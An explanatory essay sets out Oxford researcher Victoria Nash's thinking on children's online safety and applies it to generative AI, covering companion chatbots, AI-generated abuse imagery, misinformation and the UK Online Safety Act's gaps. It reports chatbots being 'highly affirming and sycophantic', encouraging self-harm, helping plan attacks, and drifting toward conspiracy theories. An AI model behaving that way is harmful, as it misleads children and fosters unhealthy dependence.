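# Victoria Nash on the risks generative AI poses to children

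## Who Victoria Nash is and how she thinks about children's safety online

Victoria (Vicki) Nash is a policy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford that studies how digital technologies affect society. She works on children's use of the internet and on government rules to protect them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has recently become part of that field, largely because children now use chatbots for schoolwork, advice and company. Nash has said rather little about generative AI itself. But she has developed a detailed view of online safety over two decades of work on filters, social media and internet-connected toys, and her scattered remarks on AI are easiest to understand as part of that view.

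### Career, advisory roles and funding

Nash trained in politics rather than computing. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile lists a first degree in politics, philosophy and economics, a 1999 Oxford doctorate in politics and a research post at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. She joined the Oxford institute in 2002. In *Academia meets tech policy*, a University of Oxford interview from February 2020, she recalled that the young department wanted a "research broker" to take its findings to government, industry and civil society. It hired her although she had no experience of the technology industry.

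Nash became director of the Oxford Internet Institute in March 2021 (Nash, 2024). The institute confirmed that her term would end in December 2025 and that Scott Hale would succeed her in January 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). She now writes as Associate Professor and Senior Policy Fellow.

In an undated declaration of interests on her profile, Nash lists her funders over the previous five years as UK taxpayers, the government department then responsible for digital policy, the Oak Foundation, Luminate, Oxford's John Fell Fund and Google UK. She also lists unpaid service on two panels at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, on the UK Council on Internet Safety, on a research network of the anti-trafficking group ECPAT, and on advisory boards for particular projects at Facebook, Google and Parentzone, which advises families about digital life. She has disclosed elsewhere that she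 sits on the Advisory Board of Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation whose web portal she once described as "industry-led".

These ties are relevant to judging Nash's arguments. She opposes shutting children out of online services, and the companies that run those services would lose young users if governments did so. Her declaration is not evidence that the money shaped her argument, and she also wants the law to hold the same companies responsible for their design choices, which would burden them. Her work advising Ofcom is likewise relevant to her comments in 2024, when she praised the regulator's expertise and asked for patience while it works.

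Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law that requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. A different regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is responsible for the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which covers how online services that children are likely to use should handle children's data. Nash thinks well of both the Act and the Code, and in 2024 she advised the next government to see how they worked before changing the law.

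### The argument from rights and autonomy

Nash (2024) gave the most compact version of her general argument in *An online safety agenda for the next UK government*, published the day before a general election. The article covers online technology as a whole and mentions AI twice. It first refers to the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, and later suggests that schools' and parents' worries about AI might make this a good time to teach media literacy (the ability to judge online content and to understand how digital services work and make money).

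Her starting point is that risks and opportunities "go hand-in-hand". In *The Politics of Children's Internet Use*, Nash (2019) had already argued that the two are linked, not merely that the internet contains both. Drawing on earlier research, she noted that older and more sophisticated users, and children from middle-class homes with better access, run into more risk online because they do more there. She also discussed forums where young people talk about self-harm or eating disorders, which can make damaging behaviour seem normal but can also be the one place where a vulnerable teenager talks without being judged. If the same conversation does both, a filter that blocks it to prevent the harm will also remove the support.

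She also distinguishes risk from harm. A child who comes across pornography has met a risk but may not have been harmed, and many studies measure only the risk. With Vera Slavtcheva-Petkova and Monica Bulger, Nash searched journal articles published between 1997 and 2012 for ones that recorded harm. In the University of Sydney's *Evidence on the extent of harms experienced by children*, she reports that they found 148, on health, sexual exploitation and bullying. Estimates of how many children suffer cyberbullying ranged from 9% to 72%, even among similar age groups, which suggests how loosely researchers had defined it. The review is useful as a warning about method, but it ends a decade before children had chatbots, so it can't show how much harm chatbots do.

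Nash's second premise is that children have rights to get information, to express themselves, to take part in society and "even to play". In the 2019 chapter she ties this moral and legal claim to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children's speech and access to information as well as their wellbeing. She complains that policy tends to rank the rights to speech and information below the right to protection, even when the harm is "uncertain or unlikely".

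Nash also emphasises autonomy, and thinks that debates about online safety assume too quickly that children need protecting more than empowering. In *The digital lives of children*, a December 2024 Oxford Internet Institute podcast with her colleague Katya Hertog, she explained that autonomy for teenagers includes learning to take risks, having some private space and maturing emotionally. None of this happens at a set age, and young people get better at handling risk partly through experience of it. In *Is an under-16 social media ban the right course?*, Nash (2026) argued that denying young people any say over the risks they take also denies them the chance to develop resilience.

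From these premises Nash concludes that protecting children by keeping them out has drawbacks that policy must take into account. She objects to preventing use or banning devices "without thinking about the opportunities lost", which leaves room for a ban whose supporters have considered those losses and still judge it worthwhile. In her January 2026 article she offers something close to a test, under which a ban succeeds if it reduces the worst harms "without too great a negative impact on all".

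Nash explains what children would lose under a ban most clearly in her most recent statement, a response to the government's June 2026 plan to ban under-16s from social media. Nash (2026), in *Is banning under-16s from social media protection or exclusion?*, lists access to news, at a time when the UK is preparing to give 16-year-olds the vote; support for disabled and LGBTQ+ teenagers; and the online videos that around 40% of 8- to 17-year-olds use to learn things, pursue hobbies or get help with schoolwork. Children seem to see a loss too. LSE's *Social Media Bans* reports that most of the children in an EU Kids Online survey agreed, somewhat or strongly, that an age ban would limit their freedom and rights, though this doesn't show how large the loss would be.

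In the podcast Nash also wanted "bigger and better aspirations" for families' use of technology, and said the aim was "not just about keeping people safe, it's about flourishing". By that standard, a policy that prevented every online harm would still be a poor one if it left children with little worth doing online.

### A six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old

How much of this applies to chatbots depends a good deal on the child. Suppose a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old are each using a chatbot alone. These examples are not Nash's, but they apply her premises.

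The six-year-old doesn't need to read to use generative AI. Nash has followed this change for years. In the podcast she described how tablets produced the "preliterate" internet user, and how young children are now surrounded by smart toys and other devices that don't look connected to anything. The child can benefit by asking why the moon follows the car or making up a story with the machine, and play is on Nash's list of rights. But she has very little of the capacity that the autonomy premise relies on. She can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, and she doesn't know that a company may be keeping the conversation, a worry Nash raised in 2019 about toys that talk. In the 2020 interview Nash observed that a Google search offers a choice of sources while Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, gives "a one-word answer". Nash was talking about people in general, but a six-year-old is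 especially unlikely to notice that the choice has gone.

A rule against solo use would also take little away from children at this age, because they would keep most of the opportunity with a parent sitting beside them. Such a rule therefore looks fairly easy to defend on Nash's own premises.

A 16-year-old who has to use a chatbot with a parent sitting alongside loses much of what made it worth having. Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI research* found that nearly half of the children who use AI chatbots use them for schoolwork, and that almost a quarter have asked them for advice, including by rehearsing conversations they wanted to have with friends. In Australia, UTS (2026) reports that 79% of 10- to 17-year-olds have used an AI assistant or companion, and that one in five of those users turned to it daily for advice on matters such as health, feelings and life's difficulties. Teenagers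 won't ask some of these questions in front of a parent. Nash said in the podcast that she worried about losing the private space in which teenagers work out their sexuality or gender identity, or cope with a controlling parent. She was talking about parents monitoring phones, which is also the subject of *The Role and Impact of Parental control Technologies in Parent-Teen Relationships* (Hertog, Nash and Weinstein, 2025), which ran seven focus groups with 16- and 17-year-olds. Her concern about privacy readily extends to chatbots, but the evidence behind it is about phone monitoring.

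Other parts of the argument apply less well to chatbots. Many of the things Nash says teenagers lose when they lose access to social media involve other people, such as the communities that support disabled and LGBTQ+ teenagers. A chatbot supplies information and perhaps practice, but talking to it isn't taking part in society. So a sixteen-year-old who lost access to a chatbot would lose less in this respect than one who lost access to Instagram.

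Valuing autonomy can also be a reason to object to some products. UTS describes AI companions, which act as a friend or romantic partner, as "highly affirming and sycophantic", and *Talking to machines* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, includes emotional overreliance among the risks of AI assistants and companions. If growing up means maturing emotionally, it is doubtful that a partner who always agrees will help. In her June 2026 article, Nash mentions the government's plan to bar under-18s from intimate or romantic conversations with chatbots, but she criticises the social media ban and does not separately assess the chatbot rule.

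The two cases differ because autonomy matters more as a child gets older. *Leave them kids alone?*, a paper on gradual autonomy and the right to privacy in children's online lives, bases its argument on this idea, which also comes from the UN Convention. Nash needs a similar idea, because without it her premises would protect the six-year-old's time alone with the machine as firmly as the sixteen-year-old's.

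### When the harm is grave

Someone could accept all of Nash's premises and still want children kept away from chatbots. She concludes that lost opportunities count but doesn't say how much, and some harms may be bad enough to outweigh any amount of help with homework. Death is permanent, while a fifteen-year-old who loses access to a chatbot can get it back at eighteen.

People who make this case about chatbots offer evidence. Digital Rights Foundation's *Oversight Board Comment Submission* (2026), on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, cites a March 2026 UK inquest into a teenager's suicide. In Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026), Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate compares chatbots with social media: "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one". The same article describes a report, *Killer Apps*, which found that eight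 out of ten chatbots would help teenage users plan violent attacks.

Nash's distinction between risk and harm answers part of this objection. A test showing that a chatbot will help with an attack identifies a risk, but it doesn't establish how many teenagers ask for such help or what they do next. The distinction is much less useful in the case of a suicide. One inquest doesn't show how common such deaths are, but the objection can hold even if they are rare, because it rests on their being terrible and, in some cases, preventable.

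She accepts that grave harms exist. In June 2026 she wrote that some young people "undoubtedly" suffer serious harms at the hands of irresponsible social media companies. The 2019 chapter sets aside activities that illegally harm children, such as making or circulating abuse images, and covers only things that *may* pose a risk. She also considers the precautionary view that, under uncertainty, it is better to prevent possible harm, especially to vulnerable people, and doesn't really refute it. She accepts that moral and cultural reasons can justify acting on thin evidence, but warns against measures whose main value is "symbolism", or being seen to do something.

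Her disagreement with supporters of a ban is therefore mostly about whether exclusion prevents the grave harm. She expects determined teenagers to break the rules or move to riskier places. Dunn (2026), in *The social media ban won't work. It's still a good thing*, accepts that some teenagers will get around a ban but thinks it is worth having even if only some under-16s benefit. That is a fair reply and is consistent with Nash's test, since an imperfect ban could still reduce the worst harms without depriving teenagers of too much. Both are writing about social media, and the balance could be different for chatbots, particularly companion products, because a sixteen-year-old loses less by not using them.

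The 148 studies contained little evidence that young people with no earlier sign of vulnerability often suffer severe harm. This suggests focusing on the children most at risk instead of restricting everyone. But a chatbot company may not know which of its users are most at risk, and they may be the same teenagers who most want somewhere private to talk.

Nash criticises bans, but she accepts some age-based limits on children's access to technology. In her 2024 article, she accepts that parents should make informed decisions about how old a child should be before getting a smartphone, and she doesn't insist that social media be open to everyone above the minimum age, let alone below it. But she distrusts relying on a single age cutoff. In 2019 she wrote that laws setting an age for consenting to data processing can hold back children who understand the risks early, while letting in others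 who are old enough but still struggle to see them.

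## What generative AI changes: companion chatbots, sexual abuse imagery and misinformation

Nash made her clearest remark on generative AI and children on 27 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT became popular. She was on a panel at the Family Online Safety Institute's annual European forum in Dublin. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII experts add their voices to the online safety debate* (2023) quotes her asking for "access to the types of new data" that would show where AI exposes children to new types of risk. She added that researchers can "bring to bear all the research we have already done", and that this research should frame the response.

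Her fellow panellists came from Microsoft and two smaller companies, GoBubble and Spectrum Labs. According to the Family Online Safety Institute's *2023 European Forum* (2023), Google hosted the event and sponsored it along with TikTok and GoBubble. The event was a sensible place to ask for data, because technology companies hold most of the records of what children type into their products and the responses they get.

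When asked on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast in December 2024 what changes she expected, Nash said she was "really bad at futurology" but was watching how AI was entering social media and the apps that adults use to monitor children. She also expected people to use data from children's apps and devices to make more and more decisions about them. Adults use much of this technology on children, so it can affect a child who has never used a chatbot.

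Nash has published very little on the three risks examined below, so the evidence on them comes from other people. Her June 2026 article mentions companion chatbots only briefly, and her 2019 chapter leaves out abuse imagery. Her comment about Alexa is relevant to misinformation, but she made it before generative AI was widely used.

Her 2023 division between new and familiar risks is still useful for sorting that evidence. A risk is familiar if existing research on children online already explains how the harm happens and who is likely to suffer it. It is new if the harm happens in a way that earlier studies couldn't have observed. In the 2024 podcast, Hertog described many of the risks as old ones "in a new guise".

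### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots such as Replika and character.ai act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Replika users choose how their companion looks, sounds and behaves, and character.ai users can create chatbots modelled on real or fictional people. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are mainly for finding information and getting work done, but children can use them as companions too.

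Leaver (2026), in *Who's Raising Our Children*, discusses a survey by the regulator eSafety of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. It found that 54% had used AI for personal or social reasons, such as asking for advice or talking about feelings, while only around 10% of teenagers had used a dedicated companion app. Most of those who discussed personal issues had first gone to the chatbot for something else, such as homework. Research limited to companion apps would miss a large share of these conversations.

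Suppose a 13-year-old has fallen out with a friend, and asks the chatbot that helped with her maths what she should do. The reply is warm and chatty, so she could easily take it as coming from someone who cares about her. She can get it at midnight, when her parents are asleep and her friend isn't answering. It also probably takes her side, whereas another friend might have told her that she was partly to blame. If she feels better without hearing that, she has a reason to go back to the chatbot next time rather than ring someone.

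Nothing in this exchange would alarm a moderator. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers this kind of risk. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety education group, summarises the paper in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), saying that the concern may lie in how a conversation develops over time rather than in any particular reply. The group adds that researchers do not yet know how often children come to rely on chatbots in this way or what the consequences are.

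Ofcom published a survey alongside the paper, under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The survey covered 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, though Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives that figure for 11- to 17-year-olds only. Among the users, 35% used one every day, 53% used them for schoolwork or homework, and 9% used them for company or for someone to talk to, or about 7% of all the online children surveyed. According to a Bengali-language news report by bdnews24.com (2026), just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with a chatbot, some of them presumably just as a game.

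An earlier study, Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025), suggests that more children feel some attachment to chatbots. Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025, and held focus groups with 27 teenagers who regularly used chatbots. Of the children who had used chatbots, 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, and 12% said they talked to one because they had no one else to speak to. Nash sits on Internet Matters' advisory board, so the study is not wholly separate from her professional circle.

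Those figures rose to 50% and 23% among vulnerable children, whom Internet Matters defines as those who receive support for special educational needs or have a health condition that requires professional help. The figures for vulnerable children are less certain than the overall ones because only about 640 children in the sample used chatbots, and only some of them were vulnerable.

Ofcom's 9% and Internet Matters' 35% are compatible because Ofcom asked children why they used a chatbot, while Internet Matters asked how it felt. A boy can open ChatGPT for help with fractions and still say it is like talking to a friend. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate poll for the phone company Vodafone, in which 31% of users aged 11 to 16 agreed they would describe a chatbot as like a friend.

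None of these surveys can show that chatbots make children lonelier, since lonely children may use them more. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland say that AI can comfort children who feel lonely or have been bullied, but they also worry about excessive use and about conversations that deepen a child's isolation. Nash made a similar point about self-harm forums, where the same conversation can both support and harm a teenager. But the replies on a forum come from other people and anyone who is worried can read them, while a child's conversation with a chatbot is usually private.

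Romantic companions are a more specific worry. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites received 44% of UK visits to AI companion sites, compared with 30% worldwide, and that most of the platforms lacked adequate age safeguards. The figures for visits aren't broken down by age, so they don't show how many visitors were children.

### AI-generated sexual abuse imagery

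AI-generated child sexual abuse material is imagery of child sexual abuse made or altered, wholly or partly, with AI. It is illegal in the UK. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK organisation whose analysts look for abuse imagery online, identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic abuse (*AI-generated child sexual abuse*, 2026). Of these, 3,440 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. Nearly two-thirds of the videos were in Category A, the most extreme.

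These figures count items, meaning individual images and videos. The foundation also counts reports. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cite a 380% rise in 2024 in reports to the foundation that contained AI abuse material it could act on. That is nearly five times as many as in 2023, but it can't be compared with the 8,029 items because one report can contain a single image or a great many.

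Neither number measures how much of this material exists, because totals depend on where analysts look. In 2023 the foundation found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month, although it judged only a minority of them illegal. Even so, a change in searching is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 13 videos to 3,440.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven known or potential harms of synthetic sexual abuse images, in response to the argument that such images have no victim. Several of these harms directly affect real children. Offenders create images of children they know, and new images of people who survived abuse years ago. They also use fabricated images for blackmail. Of the financial sexual extortion reports that made the tactics clear, 11% involved this kind of threat. The threat works because the child's family and classmates may believe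 the image is real, or may be cruel about it even if they don't.

Children sometimes use AI to make explicit images of other children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had done so. Synthetic images also make it harder to rescue victims, because investigators have to work out whether the child in an image is real. People now sell such images to order, which gives them a reason to produce more.

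The remaining harms are less certain. The paper argues that synthetic material may make abuse seem normal and may lead some people to offend who otherwise wouldn't have. The evidence for this is largely theories of sexual offending, reports from industry and charities, and arguments that predate the current technology. Someone could doubt these claims and still accept that the images hurt children, since the blackmail and the harm to survivors don't depend on what viewers do later.

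In Nash's terms, this is mostly a familiar risk on a larger scale. Researchers have studied abuse imagery, sexual extortion and bullying for years, and what they learned still applies. The main change is who can become a victim. A girl who has no phone and has never used a chatbot may be at risk because her grandfather posted a school photograph of her on Facebook.

Nash's general argument about access, that risks and opportunities go hand in hand, is about things children do online, so it doesn't help much with this case. The girl in the photograph gains nothing in return for the risk, and keeping her off AI services wouldn't protect her. Protection has to come from stopping offenders and making the tools harder to misuse, which is also the aim of new measures in the Crime and Policing Bill.

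### Misinformation and trust in chatbots' answers

A chatbot can mislead a child without anyone intending it. According to Scientific American, AI tools make mistakes and invent sources, but developers design them to sound confident, and children may be especially likely to trust conversation that sounds natural.

In the Internet Matters survey, 40% of the children who had used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, and 36% weren't sure whether to be concerned. Most (58%) thought using a chatbot was better than searching for something themselves. Although 62% of parents worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information, only 34% of parents who had talked to their child about AI had discussed how to judge whether such information was true. These answers describe general attitudes, so they don't show how often children believe something false.

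An experiment from Uppsala University in Sweden, published in September 2026, tested whether younger children would choose to ask a parent or ChatGPT a question. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), a post on an independent blog, describes the study, by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues. During 2025 they tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and a tablet running ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers gave the child 21 questions, and for each one the child chose whether to ask the parent or ChatGPT. Only the chosen one answered.

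Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means when someone keeps looking at you in silence. The researchers scored each set from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose the AI.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
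|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Understanding other people | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| Personal | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.8 means that children took about five of the seven questions to the AI. That is unsurprising for questions about the moon, but more striking is that they did so at least as readily for questions about other people's feelings and motives, which have no single correct answer and often depend on knowing the people involved. A parent might know that the silent classmate is shy, while ChatGPT had only the child's name and interests.

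Of the children, 82% said that the AI could make mistakes, as did 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 thought that a parent knew more than the AI did. Evidently, children can know that a source is fallible and still prefer it, which is a problem for lessons that mainly warn them that chatbots can be wrong.

The study has clear limits. The children all came from one Swedish university city, they used a single AI system, and they had spent more time getting used to the AI than to talking to a parent by phone. Some may have picked the AI because it was new and fun. The researchers measured which source the children chose, but didn't test whether they would believe a wrong answer.

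Trust may also depend on the subject. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research abstract from the University of Michigan, children preferred people to chatbots for questions about their own health. They thought a chatbot was fast and perhaps accurate but couldn't experience things or empathise.

Teenagers sometimes ask chatbots political questions. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 get news from chatbots. It also describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose researchers held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant beliefs. They rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots as high-risk. Companion products did worse than general assistants, and the mainstream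 chatbots became more likely to give harmful replies as the conversation went on, mostly by supporting conspiracy theories. The conversations were staged and had at most ten prompts, so they can't show what happens to a child over several months.

Most of this risk is familiar too. Children believed false things on websites long before chatbots, and media literacy lessons were already meant to address this. Nash's remark about Alexa identifies what has changed. A child looking through search results can notice that two pages disagree, but a chatbot gives one fluent answer that may not show the disagreement. Because the chatbot writes that answer for one child, a teacher or parent may never see it and get the chance to correct it.

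### Which risk is new in kind

Of the three, only companion chatbots seem to pose a new kind of risk. Research on earlier online risks has mostly dealt with what other people do, such as grooming a child, bullying a classmate or posting a video that praises starvation. A child who relies on a companion chatbot may be harmed by becoming attached to it, even if nobody has done anything like this and no single message is objectionable.

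Companion chatbots have precedents in the dolls, imaginary friends and television characters children have always loved, and Nash was already writing about talking toys in 2019. Unlike a doll, though, a chatbot can discuss a child's quarrel with a friend and suggest what to say the next day. Research on toys may help explain why children become attached to chatbots, but it can't show what happens when a chatbot gives them advice.

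Nash's request for new data matters most here, and some of her Oxford colleagues have proposed how to do the research. In *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for studying the impact of artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), a group that does not include Nash, draw on the failings of research on social media and young people's mental health. They complain that studies often treated social media as a single cause, used measures that soon went out of date and left out the most vulnerable young people. They also say too few studies followed people over time or could establish cause and effect. For AI, they want researchers to use designs that can identify causes, concentrate on the uses and outcomes that matter most, and avoid questions that assume AI is a problem.

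By these standards, asking whether a child has used a chatbot in the past six months is a poor measure. It groups a girl who looked up a French verb with a boy who talks to an invented character every night. A better study would record what children use chatbots for and follow the same children for a year or more, to see whether loneliness came before or after the heavy use. It would also include disabled children and LGBTQ+ teenagers, who in the Australian survey were more likely than others to use companion chatbots.

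Such a study would ideally include the conversations, but researchers often can't get them. Children of the Digital Age describes an earlier project in which researchers could read what young people had typed but not the chatbots' replies. Companies could supply both sides. But teenagers may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and Nash has argued that they need somewhere private to work such things out. Anyone who collects the data Nash asked for in 2023 will have to do so without taking that privacy away.

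## Whether the Online Safety Act covers generative AI

A chatbot company's duties to children under the Online Safety Act depend on how its product works, and hardly at all on how risky it is. The Act grew out of a white paper published in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and its categories suit social media and search engines better than chatbots. Only some chatbots fit any of them.

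### The scope test

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains which chatbots the Act covers. The Act applies to a chatbot that is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, meaning one on which people can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. It also applies to a chatbot that works as a search service by searching more than one website or database, and to services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, doesn't search more than one website or database for its answers, and can't generate pornography.

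User-to-user and search services have the most extensive duties. They have had to deal with illegal content since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). They must reduce the risk of people using them for crime, and remove illegal content when it appears. They must also take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also keep them away from material that is harmful to them, even if it is legal for adults, such as posts promoting eating disorders.

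The rule on pornography is much narrower. Since July 2025 it has required highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable check that the user is an adult. Ofcom describes the rule as covering images, video and audio, so it would seem not to apply to a companion chatbot that only writes sexual messages to a 14-year-old.

Ofcom's codes of practice, one set for illegal content and another for protecting children, turn the broader duties into specific measures. The measures on illegal content include complaints systems that are easy to find, moderation teams with enough staff, and systems for taking illegal material down quickly. A company can meet its duties by adopting the measures in the codes.

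Many of these measures suit posts better than conversations. If a chatbot tells a girl how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, she reads the reply immediately, and perhaps nobody else ever does. Removing it an hour later helps her little, so the company has to stop the model from writing it. Moderation would also miss a child's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. A chatbot can therefore fall under the Act and still harm children in ways that the duties barely address.

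### Four products that children might use

The clearest gap is a companion app that only talks to its user. The Act does not apply if the app writes replies from its own model, has no web search, produces no pornography and gives users no way to share anything. This is true even if the company markets the app to lonely 13-year-olds and some of them talk to it about suicide. Adding a gallery where users could post their conversations would make it a user-to-user service, but probably nobody would post the conversations that should worry the company most.

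By contrast, a platform where users share chatbots they have made is a user-to-user service, because one user can encounter what another has created and shared. A teenager talking to a character that another teenager designed may not be able to tell the conversation from one with the companion app.

An assistant that searches the web counts as a search service, but many assistants search only for some answers. A girl might ask about this week's election, and the assistant would search several news sites. She might then ask what to do about a friend who has stopped speaking to her, and it would answer from the model alone. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic. By the same reasoning, the company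 may have duties over the election answer but not over the more personal advice about the friend.

A toy with a built-in chatbot is usually in the same legal position as the companion app. If a talking bear answers a six-year-old from its own model and connects her to nobody else, the Act doesn't cover it. A bear that looks things up on several websites might count as a search service, and one that passes messages between children might count as a user-to-user service. Neither the child nor her parents are likely to know which kind of bear she has. The Age-Appropriate Design Code may limit what the manufacturer does with recordings of her voice, but not the advice the bear gives her.

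### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available inside the social network X and as a separate service, so it shows how much the test depends on where people use a chatbot.

In early January 2026, reports emerged that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took proper steps to prevent and remove illegal images, and used strong enough age checks to keep children from seeing pornography. On 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open.

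X is plainly a user-to-user service, and Ofcom treats AI-generated content that users share there like any other post. The separate Grok service is harder to regulate under the Act. Ofcom also questioned xAI in January and began assessing whether there was anything to investigate. By December the government was saying that Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok in the same way because of the Act's scope (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

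If a boy uses Grok to make a sexual image of a classmate and posts it on X, the company has duties to deal with it. If he makes the same image in a standalone app that the Act doesn't cover and keeps it on his phone, the app's owner has no equivalent duty to prevent it. The boy may be committing a crime in either case.

The pornography rule fills only part of this gap. By January, Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, for lacking robust age checks. Age checks can stop a child from using such a site, but they don't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

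If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Before a final decision, it must issue a provisional one and let the company respond, which takes time. Ofcom (2026) published another update on the Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

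### Nash's advice to "watch and wait"

In July 2024 Nash suggested that a new minister might do best to "watch and wait rather than tinker" with the Online Safety Act (OSA). Ofcom had just published detailed guidance on its proposed codes and was hiring quickly, and she thought regulators needed room to work. But she added that Parliament might still need to review and amend the Act "if the OSA's wording turns out to hinder proper accountability".

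She repeated the advice that December on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, calling herself "ever the cautious academic". She wanted to see what effect the existing rules had before deciding whether the country needed more. She also described the Act as regulating "user to user services and search services". A standalone chatbot can fall outside both categories, although she didn't discuss this. Both remarks concern the Act as a whole, so they don't show whether she would have waited to close the chatbot gap, and neither does her brief mention of romantic chatbots in June 2026.

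Her caution was reasonable at the time because the Act's main duties had not yet taken effect, and a government that rewrote it in 2024 would have had almost nothing to judge them by. Once they took effect, Ofcom began using its powers fairly quickly. By January 2026 it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. Some pornography companies had introduced age checks, and some services that people used to distribute abuse imagery had started checking uploads against known images.

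The early results for children are less encouraging. In November 2026, Baroness Keeley cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. She was chairing a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee session on the Act (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), and members and witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct the transcript. A supporter of waiting could fairly reply that nine months is a short time to redesign large services. Companies may also be complying poorly with a sound law, in which case stricter enforcement would help more than new wording.

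Neither reply works for standalone chatbots. Waiting won't make a chatbot that talks to one person a user-to-user service. It makes sense when experience will answer the question, such as whether Ofcom's codes reduce the number of children who see videos about self-harm. Ofcom can't enforce duties that a company doesn't have, and it has said that any change to its powers is a matter for the government and Parliament. Waiting could also harm children, who go on using these products in the meantime. Ofcom's guidance mentions reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm or kill themselves.

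The gap on illegal content therefore seems to meet Nash's condition. In its December announcement, the government acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections because one searches the internet and the other doesn't. That difference comes from the Act's wording and stopped the regulator from pursuing a company the way it pursued X.

Her condition is harder to apply to emotional dependence. If the Act covered a companion app, the app's owner would be answerable for illegal replies, but the duties would still do little about a chatbot that is merely too agreeable. Addressing that would require a new kind of duty, and a defender of "watch and wait" could ask for better evidence on what it should require.

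Ministers also have reason to be careful about how they close the gap, because a definition written after one scandal might cover every service that can generate text, including a spelling checker or a tool that helps programmers. Nash warned in 2019 against measures whose main value is symbolic, and a new duty could become one if thousands of harmless services had to document their compliance. This is a reason to draft the definition carefully, but a weak argument for leaving the Act as it was.

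### The new Acts of April 2026

Parliament passed two laws at the end of April 2026 that let ministers change the position. Both work largely through secondary legislation, which means detailed regulations that ministers write under powers given by an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject these regulations but not amend them. This is faster than passing a new Act, but it leaves many important choices for later.

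The Crime and Policing Act adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood explain that ministers can use it to widen the Online Safety Act's scope to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences. The power can cover any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, including a companion app with no search function and, presumably, a toy that gets its answers over the internet.

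The same Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply nudification tools. It also gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. These provisions target the makers of these tools as well as their users, which the Online Safety Act alone did not do.

The power in section 216A covers only illegal content, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a chatbot encouraging self-harm or suicide, one of the gravest risks. Stephenson Harwood give this as an example of output that is dangerous but not illegal, while the government lists it among the illegal content it wants to stop. Encouraging suicide is a crime in English law, but the offence depends on what the person intended, and a chatbot has no intentions in the ordinary legal sense. Unless the regulations deal with this directly, a company could argue that a chatbot's reply encouraging suicide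 was not illegal content.

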